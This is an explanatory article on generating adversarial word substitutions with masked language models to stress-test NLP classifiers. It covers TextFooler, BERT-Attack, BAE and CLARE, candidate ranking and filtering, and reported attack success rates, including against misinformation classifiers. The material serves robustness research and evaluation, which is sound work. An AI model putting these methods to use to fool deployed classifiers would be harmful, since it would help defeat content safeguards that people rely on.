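# Using masked language models to generate natural context perturbations that stress-test NLP models

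## What is a context perturbation, and why make one with a masked language model?

A context perturbation is a deliberate change to the words around the part of a text that decides the correct answer. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use these changes to stress-test models. If the model's answer changes when the correct answer does not, the model depended on wording that should not have mattered. Since about 2020, many researchers have generated the new words with a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

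In the sentence "The committee thanked Maria Alvarez for her careful report," the entity is "Maria Alvarez," a person's name, and the other seven words are its context. Changing two context words gives "The committee blamed Maria Alvarez for her careful testimony." The sentence now describes a different event, but Maria Alvarez is still a person, and a program that looks for names should find hers in both versions.

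Named entity recognition (NER) is a standard NLP task in which a model marks each name in a text and assigns it a type, such as person, place or organisation. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's marked names that are right, and recall (R), the share of the names in the text that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If a text has 100 names and a model marks 90, of which 81 are right, precision is 90%, recall is 81% and F1 is about 85%. A name normally counts only if the model gets both its boundaries and its type right, so marking only "Alvarez" in a longer name would not count.

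In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) altered both the names and the context in such sentences. They argued that a new name tests whether a model can use the context, while a new context tests how well it has memorised the patterns of names.

In text classification, the model gives one label to a whole text, such as positive or negative for a review, or sport or business for a news story. No single name decides the label, so here a context perturbation can change any content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb), provided the correct label stays the same. That condition makes perturbing the text much harder. Replacing "thanked" with "blamed" is harmless when the model has to find people's names, but could ruin the test if it had to judge whether the sentence is favourable.

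### Adversarial examples and black-box access

The target model is the model being tested. An adversarial example is an altered input that the target model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The idea comes from image recognition, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. In text, however, readers can see every change, and changing a single word can reverse a document's meaning, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*.

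Researchers therefore have to state which changes they will allow. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified input that fools the model and meets a set of constraints. The constraints can concern meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line, but a reader would suspect that someone had changed it. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which a method finds an altered version that the target model gets wrong.

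Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the definition as a formula. For a model F, an original text X and an altered text X′, they required F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where Sim is sentence similarity and ε is a threshold the researcher picks. To compute Sim, they used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction score close to 1. This score is an automatic stand-in for shared meaning, and the formula doesn't check that the correct answer is the same for both texts.

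Most of these methods need only black-box access, meaning the tester can send texts to the target model and see its output but doesn't know its architecture, parameters or training data. The output usually includes the model's confidence as well as its label. The search depends on the confidence score, because a drop shows that a change is working before the label flips. With white-box access, the tester can also compute the model's gradients, which show directly how sensitive the output is to each word. Black-box search is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves altered texts using only the model's inputs and outputs.

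### Synonyms from dictionaries and word vectors

Before masked language models, the obvious source of substitutes was a thesaurus. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) used WordNet, a large English database that lists synonyms, to find candidates, the words a method proposes before any filtering. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" in one news item changed the classifier's prediction from science to world news. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" in a film review changed the prediction from positive to negative. The second example is questionable, since many people would also take "laughable" as an insult to a film.

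The other source was word vectors, which represent a word by the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, including opposites. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors.

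Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the vectors to reduce a loss with three terms. The distance d between two words is 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. Each pair of known antonyms adds max(0, 1 − d) to the loss, which pushes them apart until their distance is at least 1. Each pair of known synonyms adds d, which draws them together. The third term penalises moving words apart if they started out as neighbours, which preserves most of what the original vectors had captured. Mrkšić and colleagues supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer contained antonyms, but "afford" is a verb and cannot replace "expensive" in a sentence.

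Jin and colleagues built their method, TextFooler, on these vectors, and it became a standard baseline for later work. It goes through a text as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the target model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out grammatical words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine above 0.7.
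3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, and those that push sentence similarity below the threshold.
4. Try the remaining candidates on the target model. If any of them changes the label, keep the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers confidence most, and move on to the next word in the ranking.

In 2019, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing about 14% of the words, using about 830 queries per review. Much of the effect came from choosing which words to change. On a set of short film reviews, accuracy under attack was 11.5% when the program used the ranking in step 1 and 68.3% when it picked words at random.

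It is unclear how many of those altered texts were fair tests. Jin and colleagues asked people whether each altered sentence was similar to its original, and on the short film reviews the answers averaged 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by only a few words, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure" and well below their proposed minimum of 4. In half of the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

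They then tightened TextFooler's limits until judges broadly agreed that the meaning had survived. This required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between each word and its substitute and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, plus a grammar check. Across five datasets, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Thresholds that strict probably reject some good substitutes too, but most of TextFooler's success seems to have depended on loose limits.

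One film review shows what the loose limits allow. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, report that TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." The classifier changed its verdict to negative, but the classifier is hard to blame because the sentence is no longer English. "Flick" is a fair swap for "film", but "citations" is a noun where the sentence needs a verb, and it evidently passed the part-of-speech check. The underlying fault is that each word has a single vector, whatever it means in context, so TextFooler looks up neighbours of "offers" without considering the rest of the sentence. It considers the whole sentence only when filtering, after the list of candidates is fixed.

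Alzantot and colleagues tried to fix this in 2018 by using a language model to keep only the few words on each shortlist that best fit the context. Some of their swaps read well enough, such as "horrific acting" for "terrible acting". But filtering can't add words to the shortlist that the vectors supply, so if none of those words are suitable, the swap will still be bad.

### What a masked language model adds

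A masked language model starts from the sentence instead. The best-known one is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. For any hidden token, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary of about 30,000.

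BERT is well suited to finding substitutes because it uses the words on both sides of the gap. A conventional language model works from left to right, so it uses only the words before the gap. In "This film ___ many delights and surprises", a verb like "offers" or "brings" fits largely because of the words after the gap. A model that uses those words is unlikely to suggest "citations".

Garg and Ramakrishnan made the same case with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list may replace "poor" with "broke", which can describe a person without money but makes no sense for service. A model that uses the whole sentence is more likely to suggest "terrible". Their method, BAE, was one of several from 2020, along with BERT-Attack and CLARE, that took candidate replacements from a masked language model for this reason.

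However, a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan themselves point out that if "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". The new sentence is fluent, but its correct label has flipped. A classifier that now answers "negative" is right, though a careless tester would count the answer as an error. This is the same problem as with "expensive" and "inexpensive", because BERT also learned from the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" share most of theirs. For sentiment tasks, Garg and Ramakrishnan returned to counter-fitted vectors to screen out antonyms.

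How much a change in meaning matters depends on the task. Replacing "thanked" with "blamed" is acceptable when testing a name-finding model, as long as "Maria Alvarez" still refers to a person. The same replacement can change the correct label in a sentiment test, so there every candidate needs a further check.

### Searching for one model's errors, or testing many

People run these tests either to find one model's errors or to compare many models on a fixed set of hard sentences. The techniques overlap, but the results support different conclusions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues more generally that the reason for a test should shape its method. For example, a company defending a spam filter against outsiders who cannot see inside it needs a different test from an engineer who wants the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system.

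To find one model's errors, a tester runs a new search against that model. *TextAttack* (2020) is a software toolkit for this that includes ready-made versions of 16 published attacks. It splits each attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method, which users can recombine. The search produces a list of failures specific to that model, which helps whoever has to fix it.

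Such a search is a poor basis for ranking models because each model is tested on different sentences. Success rates from different attack methods are also hard to compare unless the methods use the same constraints. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues because its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%), though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

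A fixed test set gives every model the same sentences, which people can check once, in advance. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built one for five language-understanding tasks, using 14 methods that included BERT-Attack. They ran the automatic attacks against BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. They kept only the examples that fooled all three, on the theory that these exposed weaknesses common to many models. Human annotators then checked the remaining examples. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only around 10% of the generated examples, so without this check most of the "errors" in the benchmark would have been open to dispute. The finished set has 4,978 examples, including 324 from BERT-Attack.

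The drawback of a fixed set is that its builders have to choose the sentences with the help of a model, called a proxy model, and sentences chosen because they defeat that model tend to make it look worse than its peers. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which draws on experiments with 18 pretrained models, recommends evaluating a wide range of models and never measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it. This caution also applies to Lin and colleagues, who used one of the name-finding models they were testing to pick out the hard contexts for all of them.

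## How does a masked language model propose replacement words?

Testers looking for one model's errors and researchers building a fixed test set both start by using a masked language model to list alternatives for each word they may want to change. Methods differ mainly in what text they give the model and how many of its suggestions they keep.

### The probability of a word in context

Suppose a tester hides the word at position i of a sentence x. The model computes a score s(z) for every token z in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

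p(z | x∖i) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(v))

Here x∖i means the sentence with a blank at position i, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tester sorts the words by probability, drops the original word and keeps the top K as candidates for position i.

Take "The service was poor" and hide "poor". The probabilities in this table are invented:

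| Word in the blank | Probability (invented) | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.12 | Reverses the verdict |
| terrible | 0.04 | Keeps the meaning, slightly stronger |
| slow | 0.02 | Still a complaint, but a more specific one |
| free | 0.01 | Now about the price |

The remaining 0.81 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. If these four were the most probable words and K were 2, the candidates would be "excellent" and "terrible". In a sentiment test, "excellent" is the worst choice of the four, but it ranks first because the model received only "The service was ___". The model would return the same probabilities if the hidden word were "superb".

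A probable word may also be a different part of speech from the original. The same blank accepts the verb "cancelled". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) used RoBERTa's most probable words to attack classifiers that detect misinformation. The researchers ran a part-of-speech tagger over 2,130 successful attacks that swapped a single word. Every tag stayed the same in 43.8% of them, and exactly one tag changed in another 40%. The figures for all candidates may differ, because these swaps all fooled a classifier. Still, the tag changes suggest why BAE discards any candidate whose part of speech differs from the original's.

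### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

BAE and CLARE hide the word, as in the formula above, while BERT-Attack leaves it in place and still uses the model's predictions for that position. This is possible because BERT returns probabilities for every position, masked or not. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, justify the choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If a tester hides "cat", the remaining words don't indicate a cat, and "I like the dog" is just as fluent. Leaving the word visible should steer the predictions towards words with a related meaning.

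The idea comes from lexical substitution, the older NLP task of replacing a word without changing what the sentence means. In *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019) tried both hiding the original word from BERT and leaving it visible, and found faults in each. In a sentence about a wine that was "too strong to drink", BERT suggested "hot", "thick" and "sweet" when "strong" was hidden. These can all describe a drink but mean something else. When "strong" was visible, BERT suggested "stronger", "strongly" and "hard". A visible word gets about 99.99% of the probability itself, leaving so little for the alternatives that variants of the same word and near-random words can rank as high as real substitutes.

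Zhou and colleagues solved this by partly hiding the word. BERT represents each input word as a vector, and they set about 30% of the numbers in that vector to zero. The model then has some information about the original word but must rely on the context for the rest. In the wine example, it now suggested "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard".

Zhou and colleagues compared hiding the target word fully, hiding it partly and leaving it visible. They used a benchmark from 2007 that contains 201 words in ten sentences each, with a list of acceptable substitutes for every sentence. BERT's top 50 suggestions included at least one acceptable word in 94.2% of cases when the word was partly hidden, 90.3% when it was visible and 79.5% when it was fully hidden. WordNet's synonyms included one in only 64.7% of cases.

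This favours BERT-Attack's choice over BAE's, but one good word in 50 is an easy test to pass. BERT's first suggestion was acceptable only 9.2% of the time with the word visible and 5.7% with it hidden. Partly hiding the word raised this to 13.1%. Zhou and colleagues then raised it to 51.1% by re-ranking the suggestions according to how little each one changed BERT's internal representation of the whole sentence. Checking the candidates evidently mattered more than how BERT produced them. However, *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022), a later study of lexical substitution, reports that its own experiments contradicted the low scores for unaided BERT.

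Leaving the word visible doesn't remove opposites either, so for sentiment tasks Li, Ma and colleagues also used counter-fitted vectors to filter out antonyms.

Hiding each word in turn also takes more computation than leaving the words visible, because a program has to make one masked copy of the text per word and run the model on every copy. If the words stay visible, a single run gives predictions for all positions. TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, the part of the toolkit that generates these candidates, implements both versions in this way. A film review of 215 words, the average length in one of BERT-Attack's test sets, could need 215 copies with the first design and one with the second.

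The saving in total time is smaller because the program must also query the target model with each candidate. On those reviews, Li, Ma and colleagues reported 16.0 seconds per text for BERT-Attack and 42.4 for TextFooler. They attribute the difference partly to BERT-Attack making fewer queries and partly to it not using a separate model to score the altered sentences.

### How many candidates to keep

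Garg and Ramakrishnan set K, the number of candidate words the model proposes, to 50 for BAE. BERT-Attack usually uses 48, a figure TextAttack's developers got by writing to one of its creators. A larger K gives the search more words to try. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with K, while average sentence similarity fell by less than 2%. They concluded that even the lower-ranked candidates were reasonable, but this conclusion relies heavily on an automatic similarity score.

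Software that runs "BERT-Attack" today may use a much shorter list. According to its documentation, TextAttack now uses a default K of 8 to keep the running time manageable, and users who want to stay close to the original method should raise it. OpenAttack, another toolkit for attacking text models, defaults to 36. Two results published under the name BERT-Attack are therefore hard to compare unless K is reported for both.

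A fixed K also doesn't adjust to how tightly the context limits the choice. In "the United ___ of America", hardly anything fits except "States", so most of a list of 50 words would be nonsense. Hundreds of words fit in "She bought a ___", and a list of 50 leaves most of them out.

CLARE deals with this by using a probability threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, define the candidate set as every word z that meets two conditions:

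p(z | x∖i) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

Here x_z is the sentence with z in the blank, Sim is sentence similarity, and k and ℓ are thresholds. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives CLARE's values as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7 and uses the same values in its own method. Because the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can exceed 0.005, and only a few will when the context strongly limits what fits the blank. All four words in the invented table, including "excellent", would pass the first condition.

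This threshold works only if the original word is hidden. If the word is visible and gets 99.99% of the probability, no alternative can reach 0.005, so the list would be empty. Ranking avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the words. OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack does apply a cut-off, but to the raw scores s(z) rather than the probabilities.

Recent work sometimes needs only a short list of replacement words because the search is longer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, generate 16 variants of each current text and keep up to 16 texts at each step, for up to 512 steps. A useful word missing from one list therefore has many more chances to appear.

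### Words split into pieces

BERT's vocabulary has an entry for each common word, but BERT builds rare words from smaller pieces called sub-words. "Cybersecurity", for example, might become "cyber" and "security". A visible word made of t pieces occupies t positions, and the model predicts a piece for each position separately. If the program keeps K predictions for each position, they form K to the power t combinations. With K = 48, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592.

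Most of these are not words at all, so Li, Ma and colleagues rank them by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a sequence is to a language model. If the model gives the t pieces probabilities p₁ to p_t, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(−1/t)

The program keeps the K combinations of word pieces with the lowest perplexity. For example, two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 10, so they rank ahead of two pieces with probabilities of 0.02 each, which have a perplexity of 50.

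Including split words made the attack somewhat stronger. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack reduced the target model's accuracy to 5.1% with them and 7.1% without them. The attack took slightly longer with them, at 16.0 seconds per film review instead of 14.2.

Later software takes shortcuts here. OpenAttack keeps four predictions per piece and ranks at most 24 combinations. It also computes their perplexity without the rest of the sentence, which discards the main advantage of using a masked language model. TextAttack's published code sorts the combinations by perplexity but doesn't use the sorted list. It keeps the first combinations it generated, so most candidates for a two-piece word begin with the same piece.

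BAE avoids the problem by masking the whole word with a single blank and accepting only whole words as replacements. According to correspondence from one of its creators, quoted in TextAttack, the program checks each prediction against the vocabulary of the GloVe word vectors and discards word fragments. This works however rare the original word is, because the model never receives it, but BAE cannot propose a replacement that BERT would split into pieces.

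### Filling several blanks

Some methods change several words in one sentence. The simplest way is to hide them all and fill every blank at once with the model's top predictions, but those words may not fit together. In "The committee ___ Maria Alvarez for her ___ report", suppose "thanked" and "blamed" are equally likely for the first blank, and "careful" and "careless" for the second. Choosing the two words independently gives a mismatched pair, such as "thanked" with "careless", half the time.

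Lin and colleagues therefore filled up to three blanks one at a time, from left to right, drawing each word from ranks 100 to 200 of the list. With two blanks, the model first computes probabilities for the first blank while both are empty. The program fills that blank and runs the model again, so the probabilities for the second blank depend on the word chosen for the first. If the first word is "blamed", "careless" becomes more likely for the second blank and "careful" less likely.

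The program runs the model once for each blank. The order in which it fills the blanks affects the result, because it picks the first word with the least context and never revises it. An odd first choice can shift the later words towards a different topic.

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) uses a similar procedure to alter prompts for large language models. It hides verbs and plural nouns, asks BERT for candidates and updates the sentence after each substitution. BAE hides only one word at a time, but it also takes earlier substitutions into account because it puts each new blank into the partly altered text. BERT-Attack, as described in its paper, generates all its candidate lists from the original sentence in one run. If it has already changed "thanked" to "blamed", its candidates for "careful" are still based on the original sentence, in which the committee gave thanks.

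### Replacing, inserting and merging

Swapping one word for another keeps the text the same length. CLARE can also add a word or reduce two words to one, and it uses the same fill-in-the-blank step for all three actions:

- Replace puts a blank in place of one word.
- Insert puts a blank between two existing words.
- Merge puts a single blank in place of two neighbouring words.

Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a news item about the resignation of Amit Yoran, "the government's cybersecurity chief". They list these candidates:

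| Action | Text given to the model | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project |
| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary |

TextFooler could not change "cybersecurity" because the word was missing from its word vectors. The masked language model uses only the surrounding words, and its suggestions suit the story well. They are not synonyms, since an "intelligence chief" or a government "scientist" has a different job from a cybersecurity chief. That difference may not matter for a program that sorts news by topic. One merge candidate is just "chief", which amounts to deleting "cybersecurity".

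Insertion can change what a sentence claims, even though it keeps every original word in order and so looks like the safest of the three actions. In one of CLARE's published examples, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened", which leaves open that something expected did happen.

A text of n words has up to 3n possible actions. CLARE finds the best word for each action, allows only one action per position and restricts Merge to noun phrases. In a test on 1,000 items from AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, the attack success rate was 68.1% with Insert alone, 66.7% with Replace alone and 47.2% with Merge alone. Using all three together raised the rate to 79.1% and changed fewer words than using Insert or Replace alone.

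Garg and Ramakrishnan saw a similar gain in BAE, which can replace a word or insert one beside it. On Amazon reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 36% when BAE only replaced words, to 20% when it only inserted them, and to 11% when it could do either. Average sentence similarity was 0.77 for replacement and 0.92 for insertion. Insertion probably scores higher partly because it keeps all the original words.

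### Which model makes the proposals

BAE and BERT-Attack both used BERT to propose replacements. For CLARE, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled RoBERTa (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) on the same 1,000 news items. The target was a classifier built on BERT.

| Proposing model | Parameters | Attack success rate | Sentence similarity | Words changed | Texts per second |
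|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled RoBERTa | 82 million | 79.1% | 0.76 | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 79.3% | 0.75 | 6.3% | 0.07 |
| BERT | 110 million | 78.4% | 0.71 | 8.3% | 0.06 |

The success rates are too close to separate the models on a sample of this size. But with BERT, CLARE had to change about a third more words to reach a similar success rate, and the altered texts were less similar to the originals. Distilled RoBERTa was twice as fast as the full version, with no visible loss of quality.

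Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that BERT is inefficient at attacking a classifier built from BERT because both start from the same parameters. Garg and Ramakrishnan had earlier offered the same explanation for a result on short film reviews. Replacing words with BERT's suggestions was slightly more effective than TextFooler against two older kinds of classifier, but less effective against a BERT classifier, where it left accuracy at 44%, compared with 31% for TextFooler.

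The explanation is plausible but unproven. RoBERTa was also trained on far more text than BERT, and may be better at filling blanks. If sharing parameters were a serious handicap, RoBERTa's suggestions should succeed less often against a RoBERTa classifier than against a BERT classifier. Fazla and colleagues tested them against both, and the success rate against RoBERTa was at least as high on four of five tasks. But most of the rates were close to 100%, so a handicap would be hard to detect.

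Newer models have since taken over this role. Tamber and colleagues use ModernBERT-large, an updated design of the same general type. Other methods have partly returned to word vectors. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that connect images with text, uses counter-fitted vectors to find substitutes for every word that has such a vector, to avoid words that fit the context but change the meaning.

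## How are candidates filtered by their effect on the target model?

Once a masked language model has supplied candidates, a program tries them on the target model and keeps those that push it furthest towards a wrong answer. The program cannot try every combination, because a text of W words with T candidates for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, *Searching for a Search Method*, 2020). A ten-word text with eight candidates for each word has about 3.5 billion.

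BERT-Attack and BAE therefore change one word at a time, in much the same loop as TextFooler:

1. Measure how much each word contributes to the target model's correct answer, and rank the words.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and get candidates for it from the masked language model.
3. Discard the candidates that fail the language checks, such as a check on part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and query the target model.
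5. If a candidate changes the predicted label, stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if the program runs out of words before the label changes.

### Ranking words by importance

For step 1, BERT-Attack hides each word in turn and computes its importance as

I(wᵢ) = o(S) − o(S∖wᵢ)

Here S is the sentence, S∖wᵢ is the sentence with BERT's mask symbol in place of word i, and o is the target model's logit for the correct label, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. A large positive I means that the prediction relied on the word, and a negative I means that the word favoured another label. To limit the number of changes, BERT-Attack considers only a fixed percentage of the words, starting with the highest-ranked.

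BAE deletes each word instead of hiding it, and ranks words by the fall in probability. Whether words are deleted or hidden seems to make little difference. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with synonyms from HowNet, a database of word meanings. The attack success rate was 91.9% when they ranked words by deleting them and 92.3% when they replaced each word with a placeholder.

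Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels "The service was poor" as negative, with a probability of 0.95. (The scores in this example are invented.) Hiding "poor" lowers the probability to 0.55, so the importance of "poor" is 0.40. Hiding "service" lowers it only to 0.91, and hiding "The" or "was" hardly changes it, so the program starts with "poor".

Removing one word at a time can miss the importance of words that duplicate each other. In "The service was poor and the food was awful", a classifier may stay confident when either adjective is removed, because the other is enough for a negative prediction. Both adjectives would then get low importance scores, even though the prediction depends on them jointly. Researchers still use this measure. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* describes removing each word and observing the output,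 while Fazla and colleagues added LIME, an established method for estimating how much each word influenced a prediction.

### Why damage cannot be the only test

The program now replaces "poor" with each of the four candidates from the earlier example and queries the classifier again:

| Candidate | Probability of "negative" (invented) | Predicted label | Is "negative" still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
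| terrible | 0.98 | Negative | Yes |
| slow | 0.81 | Negative | Yes |
| free | 0.42 | Positive | Doubtful |
| excellent | 0.02 | Positive | No |

A program that selected candidates only by how much they reduced the classifier's confidence in the original label would choose "excellent" and record a successful attack. But "The service was excellent" is a favourable review, so the classifier's positive label is correct. "Terrible" keeps the meaning best but is useless to the search, because it makes the classifier more confident in the correct negative label. Selecting for damage generally has this problem, because a good substitute often barely changes the score, while a word that reverses the meaning should change it.

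The language checks therefore have to remove "excellent" before the program compares scores. A part-of-speech check doesn't help, since all four candidates are adjectives. An antonym list should catch "excellent" but would probably let "free" through. The program would then stop at "The service was free" and count it as an error. If the checks removed "free" as well, the program would keep "slow" and go on to look for a replacement for "service".

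### How BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE differ

BERT-Attack and BAE both choose a position before they have tried any replacement there. CLARE compares finished edits. The three also apply different checks:

| Method | How it chooses where to edit | Checks on candidates | If several candidates change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Hides each word and ranks the falls in score | Stop words; antonyms in sentiment tasks | Takes the first one it tries |
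| BAE | Deletes each word and ranks the falls in probability | Stop words; antonyms in sentiment tasks; part of speech, for replacements; sentence similarity of 0.8 | Takes the one with the highest sentence similarity |
| CLARE | Scores the best edit at every position | Masked-model probability above 0.005; sentence similarity above 0.7 | Takes the one that most lowers the correct label's probability |

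Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "there", which BERT often ranks highly because they fit almost anywhere.

BERT-Attack has the fewest checks. It runs no sentence encoder during the search, although Li, Ma and colleagues did apply a similarity threshold to screen out altered texts that differed too much from the originals. They argued that BERT's predictions already suit the context, so there is no need to test each altered sentence for fluency. This argument is reasonable for grammar but weaker for meaning, as they acknowledged by adding the antonym filter.

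CLARE relies on its two thresholds and has no antonym list or part-of-speech check. It measures similarity within a window of 15 words around the change, because a single new word hardly affects the vector of a whole review. Some doubtful edits still pass. In one Yelp review, a customer wrote that the server was new, "but that did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turns a reassurance into a mild complaint. This edit and one inserted word changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

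Once CLARE has found the most damaging edit for each position, it applies these edits from most to least damaging until the label changes or it reaches a limit, which Liu and colleagues give as 20 edits.

Scoring finished edits avoids wasting effort on words that matter to the prediction but have no effective replacements. In a baseball report, hiding "Dodgers" may lower a classifier's confidence that the topic is sport. But if all the candidates are names of other teams, replacing the word will barely change that confidence. BERT-Attack and BAE would still try to replace "Dodgers" early on, while CLARE would rank that edit low.

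An intermediate option is to multiply a word's importance by the damage its best replacement does. Ren and colleagues used this with WordNet synonyms in 2019. In the Yelp test with HowNet synonyms, this option raised the attack success rate from 91.9% to 95.1%, but the average number of queries rose from 364 to 1,300.

One weakness of CLARE is that it scores every edit against the original text and doesn't update the scores after each edit. If two edits each have a large effect on the target model alone, the second may add little once the first is applied, for instance if both weaken the same piece of evidence.

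### What the attacks achieved in 2020

Li, Ma and colleagues ran BERT-Attack and TextFooler against BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts per task. All the target models in these experiments are now old, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

| Test set | Accuracy before attack | Method | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
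| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| | | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG News | 94.2% | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| | | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake-news articles | 97.8% | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| | | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT-Attack changed about nine words per IMDB review on average. In one published example, changing only the word "story" to "plot" flipped the classifier's prediction for a long, hostile review from negative to positive. This is a fair test because the two words mean nearly the same thing in that review.

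The differences in accuracy after attack are small. BERT-Attack's clearer advantage was needing fewer changes and fewer than half as many queries on the longer texts. It did worse than TextFooler where there was little context. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis, or does neither. On SNLI, a test set for this task with hypotheses of about eight words, altering the hypotheses reduced accuracy to 4.0% with TextFooler and 7.4% with BERT-Attack. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that replacements chosen by context make less sense in very short texts.

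TextFooler discards candidates that change the part of speech or lower sentence similarity too much, while BERT-Attack applies neither check during its search. Some of BERT-Attack's advantage may therefore come from looser rules, as some of TextFooler's advantage over an earlier genetic algorithm did.

The comparison in CLARE's paper shows how large the effect could be. Li, Zhang and colleagues added their own similarity check to every method, and BERT-Attack's attack success rate on AG News was then 63.4%. In BERT-Attack's own paper, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 10.6%, which works out to a success rate of about 89%. The check is probably not the only cause of the difference, since the two teams trained separate classifiers and sampled different news items. Li, Zhang and colleagues also kept the punctuation in their texts, because they had found that classifiers were easier to fool without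 it.

CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the same news items and changed 6.1% of the words, compared with 7.9% for BERT-Attack. TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% and changed 23.3% of the words. CLARE also had the highest success rate on the other three main test sets, beating the next best method by 3 to 7 percentage points. On Yelp reviews, the next best was TextFooler at 77.0%, with BERT-Attack at 71.8%.

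Part of CLARE's lead comes from its freedom to insert and merge words, but even its replacement-only version did about three points better than BERT-Attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues presume that this gap comes from choosing positions with the replacement already known. The evidence for that is thin, because three points is a small gap on 1,000 items and the two programs also used different masked language models and different rules for accepting candidates.

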